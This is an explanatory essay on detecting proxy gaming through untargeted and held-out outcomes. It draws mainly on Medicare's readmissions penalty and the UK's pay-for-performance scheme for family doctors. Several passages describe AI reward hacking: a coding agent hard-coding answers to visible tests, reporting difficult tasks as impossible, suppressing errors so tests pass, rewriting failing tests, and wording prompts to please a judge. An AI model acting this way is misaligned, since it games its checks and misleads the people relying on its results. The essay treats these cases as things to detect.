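# Detecting Proxy Gaming Through Outcomes That Were Not Targeted

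## What proxy gaming is, and how the readmission penalty works

Proxy gaming is improvement in a measured score that does not come from improvement in the thing the score stands for. It can arise wherever money or training depends on a score, such as a hospital's readmission rate or the share of tests that an AI system passes. The score stands in for something harder to measure, and it can often be improved without improving that thing. One way to detect proxy gaming is to check outcomes that nobody was paid or trained to improve. For example, a fall in readmissions is easier to accept as a real improvement if deaths and emergency visits hold steady, but it needs explaining if deaths rise at the same time.

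Much of what researchers know about such checks comes from the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP). Under the HRRP, Medicare (the US federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over) pays less to hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often.

### The terms

A hospital can lose money if too many of its heart failure patients return within 30 days of going home. Its 30-day readmission rate is the *target measure*, the number that someone rewards or optimizes. The *intended outcome*, which the rate is supposed to represent, is that patients recover and stay well enough to remain at home. A nurse who telephones patients in the first week and catches a wrong dose improves both. Proxy gaming improves the target measure without improving the intended outcome. For example, the emergency department might give returning patients a hospital bed overnight but bill the night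 as outpatient care, known as an observation stay. Medicare does not count an observation stay as a readmission, so the rate falls even though the patients are as ill as before.

A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, can do the same thing with tests. For example, a company might ask an agent for a program that computes shipping charges and reward it for passing twelve tests that it can read. The agent could write a program that recognizes the twelve test orders and returns the expected answers. This program would pass every test but give wrong charges for nearly all real orders. The pass rate is the target measure, and working software is the intended outcome. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system games a proxy in this way, whether during training or while doing a task.

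An *untargeted secondary outcome* is a result that the optimization may affect but that earns no reward. Examples are emergency visits after discharge for the hospital, and the prices that the coding agent's program gives for orders outside the tests. A *held-out indicator* is an untargeted secondary outcome deliberately kept out of the optimization to serve as a check. For example, the company could write fifty more test orders and never show them to the agent or reward it for getting them right. Those orders would be a held-out indicator only as long as the company kept them out of the optimization, which it could later decide not to do.

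Whether an outcome is untargeted depends on all the rewards in force. The HRRP does not reward hospitals for keeping patients alive, but another Medicare program did. Atul Gupta, an economist at the Wharton School, points out in the appendix to *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2020) that a sister program, Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, began in the same year and took account of death rates for the same conditions from 2013–14. Mortality was therefore also targeted, which makes it a weaker check on the HRRP.

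The definition of proxy gaming doesn't require intent. A hospital may start to record its patients' chronic illnesses more fully because Medicare pays more for sicker patients. Its readmission rate, once adjusted for how sick the patients are, will then look better, even though no one there was thinking about readmissions. Intent is even harder to establish for an AI system, and the definition makes it unnecessary to do so. An investigator has to show where the improvement came from, which is a question about patients or programs, not motives. The improvement may also have more than one source. If a rate falls by two points, one point might come from better care and the other from more complete records.

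### What counts as a readmission

Congress created the HRRP in March 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act. *Mandated report* (2018), by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), gives the history. MedPAC, which advises Congress, had recommended in 2008 both publishing hospitals' readmission rates and paying less to hospitals with high ones. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began publishing the rates in 2009. Penalties started in October 2012 and covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. A hospital could lose at most 1% of its base Medicare payments in the first year, 2% in the second and 3% from October 2014 on. CMS added chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and hip and knee replacement in October 2014, and coronary bypass surgery two years later.

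CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* describes the aim as better communication and coordination of care, so that patients understand their discharge plans and fewer of them have to return. The 30 days start when the patient is discharged from the first hospital stay, called the *index admission*. An unplanned readmission within that time counts against the first hospital whatever the diagnosis, even if a different hospital admits the patient.

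Gupta rebuilt the measure from Medicare claims, using program code from the team that computes it for CMS, and describes its detailed rules. An index admission must begin at least 30 days after any earlier discharge for the same condition, and the patient must leave the hospital alive. If a patient goes home after heart failure on September 20 and is admitted with pneumonia on October 5, the second admission counts as both a readmission after heart failure and a new index admission for pneumonia. Further returns within the same 30 days don't add to the penalty, because CMS penalizes the probability of any readmission, not the number of readmissions.

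Under these rules, the target measure does not fully capture the intended outcome. A patient who comes back four times in a month counts the same as one who comes back once. A patient who dies at home ten days after discharge, without returning to hospital, counts as not readmitted.

### The penalty formula

In the version that applied when the program began, as Gupta sets it out, CMS computed each hospital's penalty rate like this:

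penalty rate = (1/B) × Σ max(0, r − 1) × b

The sign Σ means that CMS adds up the result for each penalized condition. The symbols stand for the following:

- B is the hospital's total base Medicare payments for inpatient care over a three-year evaluation period. Base payments leave out supplements for training doctors and for treating many poor patients, and make up about 80% of the average hospital's Medicare reimbursement.
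- b is the part of B that the hospital received for the condition in question.
- r is the hospital's readmission rate for that condition after risk adjustment (the correction for how sick its patients were), divided by the average across hospitals. A hospital with r = 1.08 has a rate 8% above average. If the average hospital readmits 20 patients in 100, this one readmits between 21 and 22.
- max(0, r − 1) is the excess over the average, or zero where the hospital does better than average.

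Consider a hospital that earns 10% of its base payments from heart failure, 8% from pneumonia and 5% from heart attacks.

| Condition | Share of payments (b/B) | r | Excess | Contribution to penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 10% | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.80% |
| Pneumonia | 8% | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.16% |
| Heart attack | 5% | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.96% |

The penalty cuts the hospital's base payment by 0.96% for every Medicare patient it treats that year, including those with a broken wrist. On base payments of $100 million, that is $960,000. The hospital's good record on heart attacks does not reduce the penalty. If CMS gave credit for it, the penalty would be 0.71%. Gupta infers that an administrator who has to pay for improvements will concentrate on the weak departments and leave a good one alone.

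The penalty is also much larger than the cost of the excess readmissions that trigger it. An appendix to MedPAC's *Mandated report* gives the example of a hospital with 100 admissions at $10,000 each. The national readmission rate is 20%, so CMS expects 20 readmissions. The hospital has 24, but CMS adjusts this toward the national average, to 22, to reduce the effect of chance in small samples. The two excess readmissions cost about $20,000. But r is 22/20, or 1.10, and b is $1 million, so the formula yields a penalty of $100,000.

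The factor of five is one divided by the national readmission rate. It arises because the formula divides excess readmissions by *expected readmissions* and then multiplies by the payments for *all admissions*, and there are five admissions for each expected readmission. For hip and knee replacement, where about 4% of patients return, the factor is 25. MedPAC thought the incentive pointed in the right direction but warned that large multipliers raise the risk of distorting clinical decisions. Large multipliers also increase the financial reward for any method of lowering the readmission count, whether or not it helps patients.

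The first penalties took effect in October 2012, the start of fiscal 2013, and were based on discharges from July 2008 to June 2011. Congress enacted the law in 2010, more than halfway through that period. Hospitals had reason to change their behavior once they learned that penalties were coming, so studies of the program have to choose either 2010 or October 2012 as its start.

### Peer groups and the position in fiscal 2027

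Through fiscal 2018, CMS compared each hospital with all the others. Hospitals with many low-income patients tend to have higher readmission rates, partly for reasons outside their control, and in 2013 MedPAC suggested comparing them with similar hospitals. Congress required this in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Since fiscal 2019, CMS has sorted hospitals into five roughly equal groups by the share of their stays that involve patients with both Medicare and full benefits from Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

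The current regulation, which the government publishes online in eCFR's *Adjustments to the Base Operating DRG Payment Amounts*, replaces the 1 in the old formula with the median ratio of the hospital's own group:

penalty rate = (1/B) × Σ M × max(0, r − m) × b

Here m is the group's median value of r for the condition. M, the neutrality modifier, is a single factor that CMS applies to all hospitals so that Medicare saves as much in total as it would have under the old method. CMS's *Overview of the FY 2025 Hospital-Acquired Condition (HAC) Reduction Program* (2024), which also covers the HRRP, adds that a condition counts only if the hospital had at least 25 eligible discharges for it. The 3% cap still applies.

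The change can substantially affect a single hospital's penalty. If the hospital from the table were in a group with medians of 1.03 for heart failure and 1.01 for pneumonia, its penalty before the modifier would be 0.58%. In a group with medians of 0.98 and 0.99, it would be 1.24% for the same patients and the same care. Its heart attack ratio is below the median in both cases. Nationally, the groups now face similar penalties. For fiscal 2026, the trade outlet Becker's Hospital Review, in *CMS*, reported an average penalty of 0.33% for the hospitals with the most dually eligible patients and 0.35% for those with the fewest.

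*Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that CMS is reducing payments to 2,334 hospitals (80%) in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. The year before, CMS reduced payments to 2,304 hospitals (78%). The 2027 penalties are the first based on data that include patients in Medicare Advantage, Medicare's private plans. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) reports that these plans now cover more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries.

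Because the data now include many more patients, CMS also cut the evaluation period from three years to two. It ended special treatment for COVID-19 cases as well, according to its *Hospital Quality Program Updates in the FY 2026 Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025). The payment amounts in the formula, B and b, still come from traditional Medicare alone, because CMS dropped a proposal to include Medicare Advantage payments. So Medicare Advantage patients now affect a hospital's r but not the weight given to r in the formula.

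The penalized shares of 78% and 80% are not comparable, because CMS changed the patients, the period and the treatment of COVID-19 between the two years, so the rise is not evidence that care is getting worse. The share was already 81% in fiscal 2018, by MedPAC's count. More fundamentally, a high share is built into the rules, because each hospital is judged against the median of its group. About half the hospitals in a group must be above the median on any one condition, however good they all are, and one bad result out of six is enough for a penalty. If the six results were independent coin tosses, a hospital with enough cases for all of them would avoid a penalty one time in 64. Real results are not independent and many hospitals have too few cases for some conditions, which lowers the share penalized, but it would stay high even if every hospital in the country halved its readmissions.

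CMS will add a seventh measure, readmission after sepsis, to the penalty calculation in fiscal 2030. In the two years before that, hospitals will get confidential estimates of how the measure would affect their payments, so they will again be able to respond before it counts toward the penalty.

### The early finding of success, and three doubts

The program looked successful in its first years. Zuckerman and colleagues reported in 2016 that readmission rates had fallen after the law passed, and had fallen most for the conditions under penalty. In 2018, MedPAC described general agreement on both points. Its own figures, before risk adjustment, show that readmission rates fell between 2010 and 2016 by 3.0 percentage points for heart attack, 2.2 for heart failure and 1.7 for pneumonia, compared with an average of 0.7 points for conditions outside the program. MedPAC estimated that the decline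 across all conditions was saving Medicare a net total of roughly $1.5 billion a year by 2016, nearly three times what the penalties brought in.

In a survey that MedPAC cites, most hospital administrators believed the program had a "great impact" on their efforts. Readmission rates also fell for privately insured patients, whose readmissions carry no penalty under the HRRP, so some of the decline must have had other causes, or the program's effect must have spread beyond the patients it targeted. Still, readmissions fell most for the penalized conditions, as one would expect if the penalty worked.

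Proxy gaming would also produce this pattern, since hospitals had the most reason to game the measure for those same conditions. Some researchers suspected that hospitals were recording patients as sicker than before, which lowers a risk-adjusted rate without any change in care. Others asked whether hospitals were keeping returning patients overnight under observation, which does not count as a readmission. In the 2016 act that introduced the peer groups, Congress ordered MedPAC to examine whether outpatient and emergency care had grown as readmissions fell. The most serious concern was that hospitals might have avoided readmissions that patients needed, and that some of those patients might have died as a result.

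## Listing the ways a score can rise without the goal being served

Researchers raised their doubts about the HRRP after readmissions had begun to fall. By then they could compare many outcomes, some of which would change by chance. With 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A check is more convincing if someone lists, before the optimization starts, each way the score could rise without the goal being served and an outcome that would change if that happened. This also leaves time to measure those outcomes before anything changes.

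### Five routes

*Recording cases differently* improves the score without changing the work, as when a hospital records its patients' chronic illnesses more fully. British family doctors were paid for advising patients against smoking, and *Do financial incentives for delivering health promotion counselling work?* points out that they could meet the target without giving any effective counselling. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that changing the prompt (the standing instructions) of an AI system in commercial use raised the pass rate for its written reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new wording matched the vocabulary that the automated judge rewarded. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

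*Moving cases outside the measure* stops bad results from counting. Hospitals can do this with observation stays. British doctors could exclude patients from a target if they judged the treatment unsuitable, a practice called exception reporting. They excluded 13% of patients from the influenza immunization target in 2005, according to *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain*. Some of those patients should not have had the vaccine, so the figure alone is not evidence of gaming, but a jump in exclusions after payments began would need explaining. If a developer scores only the tasks a coding agent completes, the agent could do something similar by reporting difficult tasks as impossible to run.

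*Choosing easier cases* keeps difficult ones out of the count. A hospital might transfer frail patients elsewhere, or an agent that selects its own work from a queue might take the simple requests.

*Shifting effort away from unrewarded work* harms something other than the rewarded task by neglecting it. *Directly damaging the intended outcome* means the action that raises the score also causes the harm. For example, an emergency department might send home a returning patient who needs a bed. A coding agent might suppress an error that would crash a program, so the program passes its test but continues running with corrupted data.

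The table gives one indicator for each route and the direction in which gaming would move it.

| Route | Hospital indicator | Direction | AI indicator | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording cases differently | Diagnoses recorded per admission | Up | Gap between the judge's score and an independent count of correct results | Up |
| Moving cases outside the measure | Observation stays and emergency visits within 30 days of discharge | Up | Share of tasks abandoned or reported as impossible | Up |
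| Choosing easier cases | Average age and number of earlier hospital stays among admitted patients | Down | Share of difficult tasks among those attempted | Down |
| Shifting effort | Readmissions for conditions without a penalty | Up | Security flaws in code that passes its tests | Up |
| Damaging the intended outcome | Deaths within 30 days of discharge | Up | Features that worked before the agent's change and fail after it | Up |

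The indicator for easier cases uses patients' ages and earlier hospital stays because a hospital cannot easily alter them. If it used recorded illness, a hospital could admit healthier patients and hide the change by recording their illnesses more fully.

Surveys of reward hacking usually group cases by the weakness that an AI system exploits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes superficial features (such as length), shortcuts in reasoning, flaws in the judge, and the surrounding tools and tests. An agent that rewrites a failing test exploits the surrounding tools and tests. For choosing an indicator, though, this case belongs with changes in recording, because the recorded result has changed but the program has not improved. Running the original test again would expose it.

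An indicator that moves as predicted does not prove that the hospital or AI system raised its score by the suspected route. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of language models, warn that identifying the type of proxy failure requires evidence of the mechanism, not just a symptom. Deaths after discharge might rise because hospitals turned away people who needed readmission, or because the patients they treated were sicker to begin with. The other rows help distinguish these explanations. If the patients' average age and number of earlier stays also rose, sicker patients are the more likely explanation.

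### Why effort moves to the rewarded task

The standard explanation for effort shifting comes from economics, where the *principal* sets the reward and the *agent* does the work. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure and reward performance. They answered that most jobs contain several tasks, and rewarding one also affects how much attention the others get.

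In one example, a contractor remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. The homeowner pays the contractor αx + β, where x is measured timeliness, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. How burdensome the work is for the contractor depends only on the total attention they give it, however they divide it.

With a fixed wage (α = 0), the contractor works until more work would be unpleasant. The contractor doesn't mind how those hours are spent, so is willing to divide them as the homeowner prefers. With any positive bonus for finishing early, an hour spent on detail takes as much effort as an hour spent on speed but earns no bonus, so the contractor spends no time on detail. If a careless job is worthless to the homeowner, the best contract has no bonus, even if timeliness can be measured perfectly.

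Suppose a nurse has 10 hours a week to split between phoning heart failure patients after discharge and reviewing the medicines of patients with kidney disease. Spending h hours a week on either task prevents 10 × √h complications a year, so each extra hour prevents fewer than the one before. The hospital then offers a bonus for each complication that the calls prevent, and nothing for the medicine reviews.

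| Situation | Hours (calls, reviews) | Prevented by calls | Prevented by reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, hours divided for the patients' benefit | 5, 5 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| Bonus for calls, nurse responds only to pay | 10, 0 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 |
| Bonus for calls, nurse also gives weight to patients' needs | 8, 2 | 28.3 | 14.1 | 42.4 |

If the nurse responds only to pay, the rewarded result improves by 41% while the total falls by 29%. If the nurse also cares about the patients, the rewarded result still improves by 26%, but the total falls by only 5%. A hospital that looked only at the calls would see a success in both cases, but it could find the problem by checking the reviews.

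The last row of the table uses a formula from *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), which applies the multitask model to AI systems. In the formula, λ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the principal's real aims, drives behavior. An evaluated task has the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is its weight in the evaluation and w is its true value. An unevaluated task has only the weight (1 − λ)w. With λ = ½ and r = w = 1, the calls have a weight of 1 and the reviews ½, which produces the split of 8 hours on calls and 2 on reviews.

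Wang and Huang divide each weight (r) by the task's true value (w) to get a *distortion index*, which they propose calculating before releasing an AI system. Developers can often compute r directly from the reward model, the network that scores answers during training, and estimate w by asking experts or users. If the reward model gives too much weight to pleasing the user relative to accuracy, the index predicts flattery.

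The index is seriously limited as a guide to choosing held-out indicators. Every unevaluated aspect of quality has the same value, 1 − λ, so the index cannot show which to watch first. It also covers only the aspects that someone has thought to name. Naming them all gets harder as agents gain tools, because an agent can misuse each tool and can also combine two tools badly. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 aspects to check and 20 tools give 210. A list for such an agent will be incomplete, which is a reason to include some broad indicators, such as how often users have to redo the work.

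The prediction that unrewarded work will suffer also depends on the tasks competing with each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a teacher whose pupils take tests of basic skills but not of higher-order thinking. For a teacher who does not mind risk, and who does some of both kinds of teaching, the best bonus rate for basic skills is

α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on teaching basic skills and thinking skills, respectively. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ measures how much effort on teaching thinking skills raises the cost of further effort on that same task. Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If the tasks compete, with C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5, the best rate is 6. If they help each other, with C₁₂/C₂₂ = −0.5, the best rate is 14.

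Work on one hospital task can also help with another. A nurse who calls a patient about heart failure may discover a kidney problem, so unrewarded outcomes can improve along with the score. Wang and Huang's proof doesn't cover this possibility, because in their model effort on one aspect of quality never improves another. The "up" in the table's row on effort is therefore a prediction that may be wrong.

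### Objectives that leave out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes, where people are better off with more of each. An AI system optimizes an objective that counts only some of these attributes. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond a certain point more of one means less of another. The system continues until its objective is as high as it can go.

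If this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes. That would raise the objective, so the state would not have been final.

Whether people end up worse off depends on two further conditions. The first is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious harm. The second is that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. When both hold, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level.

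Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. People value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. The objective counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being.

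| Stage | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best point for people | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End of optimization | 7.1, 7.1 | 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while the true value rises and then falls. Someone who checked only early on would find a real improvement and miss the later loss. Evaluators therefore need to keep measuring held-out indicators for as long as the optimization continues.

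The result does not apply if the attributes do not compete for resources, or if something holds the omitted ones constant, as a legal minimum for staffing might. It also does not apply if optimization stops early enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps increase the value people get if the objective counts the attributes that give them the most value per unit of resource, and if the system sacrifices other attributes only when this helps the objective. In the example, revenue and engagement give the most value per unit at the start. Once all four attributes reach 5, they are equally valuable at the margin, and the guarantee ends. A person monitoring all four could change the objective at that point.

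Other theoretical work also supports limiting optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an imperfect objective can still produce an improvement if the system's capabilities are limited enough. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the true reward often rises before it falls during optimization. An early stopping rule can prevent the fall if developers can bound how far the measured reward differs from the true one, but it can also forgo some real improvement.

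The harm from selecting for high scores also depends on how the errors in the score are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a score as true quality plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, selecting for high scores does little harm. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores are mostly due to error, and among the top scorers a higher score goes with lower quality. An investigator should therefore inspect the top scorers separately, because an average over all cases could hide this reversal.

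### Effort shifting in British general practice

The best-measured case of effort shifting in health care comes from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which the UK introduced in 2004. The framework made up to 25% of family doctors' income depend on quality targets. For example, doctors earned money for testing cholesterol in patients with diabetes, but not in patients with peripheral arterial disease.

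Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (2011), compared 23 rewarded activities with 19 unrewarded ones, using the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They projected each activity's 2000–01 to 2002–03 trend forward and compared the projections with what practices did in the first and third years of the scheme. They left 2003–04 out of the trend because doctors already knew the coming targets. They analyzed measuring and prescribing separately because achievable rates differ between the two and practices treat them differently under the scheme. In 2005–06, for example, practices excluded an average of 3% of patients from measurement targets but 13% from targets for treatment or prescribing.

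| Activity | Difference from trend, year 1 | Difference from trend, year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded measurement | +14.5 points | +3.9 points |
| Unrewarded measurement | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Rewarded prescribing | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unrewarded prescribing | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Unrewarded care showed no clear change in the first year but was below its trend by the third. An evaluation that ended after a year would have found large gains and no apparent harm to unrewarded care. Unrewarded care kept improving, but more slowly than its trend. The average rate for unrewarded measurement rose by 6.3 points between the first and third years.

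The size of the shortfall depends on the projections, some of which were hard to meet. Blood glucose testing for patients with high blood pressure rose from 25% to 46% in the two years before 2002–03. The projection from that trend was 91% by 2006–07, but practices reached 78%. Growth that fast usually slows by itself as fewer untested patients remain. Some rewarded activities also fell short of their projections, including cholesterol testing in diabetes, which reached 92.8% against a projected 96.3%. Payment began everywhere at once, so Doran and colleagues had no unpaid practices to use in testing whether the old trends would have continued.

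The gains in rewarded care are also uncertain. Five of the six activities that improved most in the first year consisted of recording whether patients smoked. Practices may have begun asking more patients or writing down answers they already had.

Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*. For rewarded activities, the median gain over the earlier trend was 6.1 points after one year and only 0.7 after three. Their figures for activities that were never rewarded all come from Doran and colleagues, so they do not independently confirm the shortfall. Some of the other studies found the opposite effect, with more recording of risk factors and more advice on quitting smoking among patients for whom doctors received no payment. The evidence suggests that effort shifted modestly, and not in every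 kind of care.

### Choosing a useful indicator

A useful indicator shares a cause with the intended outcome. Good control of diabetes keeps patients healthier and prevents some hospital admissions, so admissions are a reasonable check on payments for diabetes care. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which preventable admissions for conditions covered by the UK scheme fell relative to those for other conditions, by 2.7% in the first year and 7.7% by the third. This is better evidence that patients benefited than more complete records would be, although other policies introduced in the same period may have contributed to the fall.

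The indicator must also earn no reward from any program, which counts against hospital deaths, since Medicare rewards low death rates separately.

An outcome used to detect gaming should be hard to manipulate. Blood pressure readings are a poor choice because a doctor can round one down in a second, while a hospital's record of an emergency admission is harder to change. In the UK scheme, readings that counted toward payment were systematically lower than readings at other times of the year, and they clustered at the payment target. Ho and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure such programs independently instead of relying on the data that doctors submit for payment.

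Finally, the indicator has to respond soon enough for someone to act on it. Better blood pressure control may take years to affect deaths. Deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital are known much sooner, but they are too few to reveal a small change at a single hospital. If 300 heart failure patients go home in a year and 10% die within a month, the hospital expects 30 deaths, and chance will typically move that number up or down by about five. The hospital could not distinguish a real increase of three from chance, but the same increase across hundreds of hospitals could be clear. A hospital can track emergency visits monthly for an early warning, while Medicare looks for changes in deaths nationally.

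## Checking whether coding or score adjustment produced the gain

A score can improve because someone changed how cases are recorded or how the score is adjusted. This is often the easiest explanation to test, because an investigator can recalculate the score from existing data under the old rules. Researchers who did this for the HRRP all found that hospitals had begun to record more illnesses, but they disagreed about whether this explained half of the extra fall in readmissions or almost none of it.

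### How risk adjustment works

Sicker patients return to hospital more often, so a fair comparison between hospitals or years has to allow for how sick the patients were. A common formula is

adjusted rate = overall mean × observed rate ÷ expected rate

The observed rate is the share of patients who returned. The expected rate is the share that a statistical model predicts from the patients' ages, sexes and recorded illnesses. The overall mean is a constant that turns the ratio back into a percentage.

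Suppose the model predicts an 18% chance of readmission for a heart failure patient, or 24% if the record also lists kidney disease. If a third of a hospital's patients have kidney disease on their records, the expected rate is 20%. If the observed rate and the overall mean are also 20%, the adjusted rate is 20 × 20/20, or 20%. The hospital then starts recording kidney disease more thoroughly, and the share rises from a third to a half, although its patients are no sicker and the observed rate is still 20%. The expected rate rises to 21%, and the adjusted rate falls to 20 × 20/21, or 19.05%, without any readmissions being prevented.

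Fuller coding can distort the national trend without changing penalties. The penalty depends on how a hospital compares with the average, so if every hospital's expected rate rises in the same proportion, no hospital gains on the others. But anyone who compares adjusted rates from year to year will see a false national improvement of almost one point. That error is large compared with the actual fall in MedPAC's unadjusted rates for the three original conditions, which was only 1.7 to 3.0 points in six years.

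### How much of the fall came from coding

The University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction* summarizes a 2018 study by Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues. They used 6,302,389 admissions from 2008 to 2014 to compare 3,259 hospitals subject to the HRRP with 1,115 that were not. They attributed 63% of the reduction in readmissions to how hospitals coded diagnoses. The number of secondary diagnoses (illnesses other than the main reason for admission) rose by 39% at hospitals facing penalties and by 20% at the others.

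Ibrahim and colleagues could not tell whether hospitals had inflated their records or patients had become sicker, though the larger rise at hospitals facing penalties looks suspicious. Andrew Ryan, one of the researchers, added that hospitals might have recorded too little before the program rather than too much after it. The 20% rise at hospitals not subject to penalties also suggests another cause.

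Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, identified one in the electronic form that hospitals use to bill Medicare. The old version had room for nine diagnoses, plus a tenth code for the external cause of an injury, while the new version had room for 25 diagnoses. CMS encouraged hospitals to use the new version from January 2011 and required it a year later.

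In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. In January 2011, 15% did, and 70% listed eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer hardly changed. This pattern fits a change in the form used to list diagnoses better than deliberate exaggeration, because a hospital that wanted its patients to look sicker could also have added diagnoses to the records that still had space.

Ody and colleagues then calculated adjusted readmission rates in two ways for about 7 million admissions for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. One version used every diagnosis on patients' claims from the previous year. The other ignored everything after the ninth diagnosis on each claim. The two versions were practically identical until December 2010, when they began to separate. An interrupted time series, which compares trends before and after known dates, gave these yearly changes:

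| Period | All codes | First nine codes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law (January 2007 to March 2010) | −0.18 points | −0.17 points |
| Between the law and the penalties (April 2010 to September 2012) | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| After penalties began (October 2012 to November 2014) | −0.44 | −0.56 |
| Extra yearly decline once the law had passed (second row minus first) | −1.04 | −0.54 |

Ignoring the later codes reduced the extra decline by 48%, but still left a fall of 1.35 points beyond the earlier trend over the 30 months before penalties began. Once penalties began, the gap between the versions reversed and became much smaller, as expected if most of the distortion came from a single change of form.

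Ody and colleagues think the change in the form's limit on diagnoses is a more natural explanation than gaming. The HRRP's adjustment relies on diagnoses from the year before the index admission and leaves out many that appear only during it, so hospitals would have had to record more illnesses during patients' earlier care to game it. The change in the form can also explain why coding rose more at the hospitals facing penalties, because their patients had more diagnoses to begin with and the old limit had left out more of them. Ody and colleagues also question the comparison groups in earlier studies.

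The 63% estimate from Ibrahim and colleagues includes the whole effect of higher coded severity, whatever its cause, while the 48% estimate from Ody and colleagues includes only the effect of the codes after the ninth. Neither figure is an estimate of how much hospitals cheated.

### The dispute over the size of the effect

CMS's official measure uses hospital, outpatient and physician claims, so an illness that does not fit on a hospital's form may still be picked up from a doctor's bill. The measure's designers chose this partly because they worried that hospitals could game a measure based on hospital records alone. In *Isolating Effects of Medicare Code Slot Expansion on Longitudinal Risk Assessment* (2019), Khera, Altaf and colleagues, a team that included designers of the measure, examined 4.8 million hospital stays from 2008 to 2012. When the form changed, patients' predicted risk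 of readmission jumped if it was calculated from hospital claims alone, but there was no significant jump once all the outpatient and physician claims were included. Khera and colleagues argue that Ody and colleagues' result overstates the effect on the official measure because it left out some of those claims.

*Association Between Diagnosis Code Expansion and Changes in 30-Day Risk-Adjusted Outcomes* (Gilstrap, Wadhera and colleagues, 2021) also found little effect in 2.2 million hospital stays for heart attack and heart failure. In hospital claims, the average number of diagnosis codes per heart attack patient rose by 39% with the new form. But the adjustment groups codes into broader categories, and the number of categories per patient rose by only 10%. With hospital claims alone, the adjusted readmission rate for heart attack in 2013 was 14.50% using all codes and 14.69% using the first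 nine. For heart failure, the rates were 19.87% and 19.97%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 48%. Missing outpatient claims can't fully explain the difference, since Gilstrap and colleagues saw little difference even without them. But they left out pneumonia, which Ody and colleagues included. Their formal comparison of trends was also too imprecise to rule out much, with a 95% confidence interval around the 2009 heart attack rate of 18.9% that ran from below zero to 56%. Their central estimates are more informative and imply that the extra codes added at most 0.3 points to a fall of about 3 points between 2009 and 2013, whereas the estimates by Ody and colleagues imply about 1.25 points over 30 months.

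The coding change clearly inflated the number of recorded illnesses. Its effect on adjusted readmissions depends on which claims and which model the evaluator uses, so reporting only one adjusted figure hides that uncertainty.

### Whether patients were really sicker

In an update to its 2018 report, MedPAC argued that if patients were becoming sicker, an adjustment should give hospitals credit for it. MedPAC accepted that fuller coding accounted for some of the rise in recorded severity but held that part of the rise was real, citing evidence that does not depend on diagnosis codes for secondary illnesses.

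The first evidence is that fewer people entered hospital. Between 2010 and 2017, initial admissions for heart failure fell from 18.0 to 16.4 per 1,000 beneficiaries. Pneumonia admissions per person fell by 21.9%, though a temporary change in coding rules in 2017 exaggerates that figure. Doctors tend to treat simpler cases outside hospital, so the patients who still enter hospital are probably sicker on average.

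MedPAC also looked at where heart failure patients went when they left the hospital. The share going home without home health care fell from 49.1% to 45.1%. The share going home with home health care rose by 2.3 percentage points, the share going to hospice by 1.4, and the share going to skilled nursing facilities by 0.4. The patients' average age rose from 80.5 to 80.8.

This evidence supports the direction of MedPAC's argument but is little help in estimating the size of the change. The increase in age is tiny. Discharge destinations depend on hospital policy as well as illness, and a hospital trying to prevent readmissions has a reason to arrange home care for patients it would once have sent home without help. MedPAC acknowledges that the share due to coding is difficult to separate from the share due to better outcomes.

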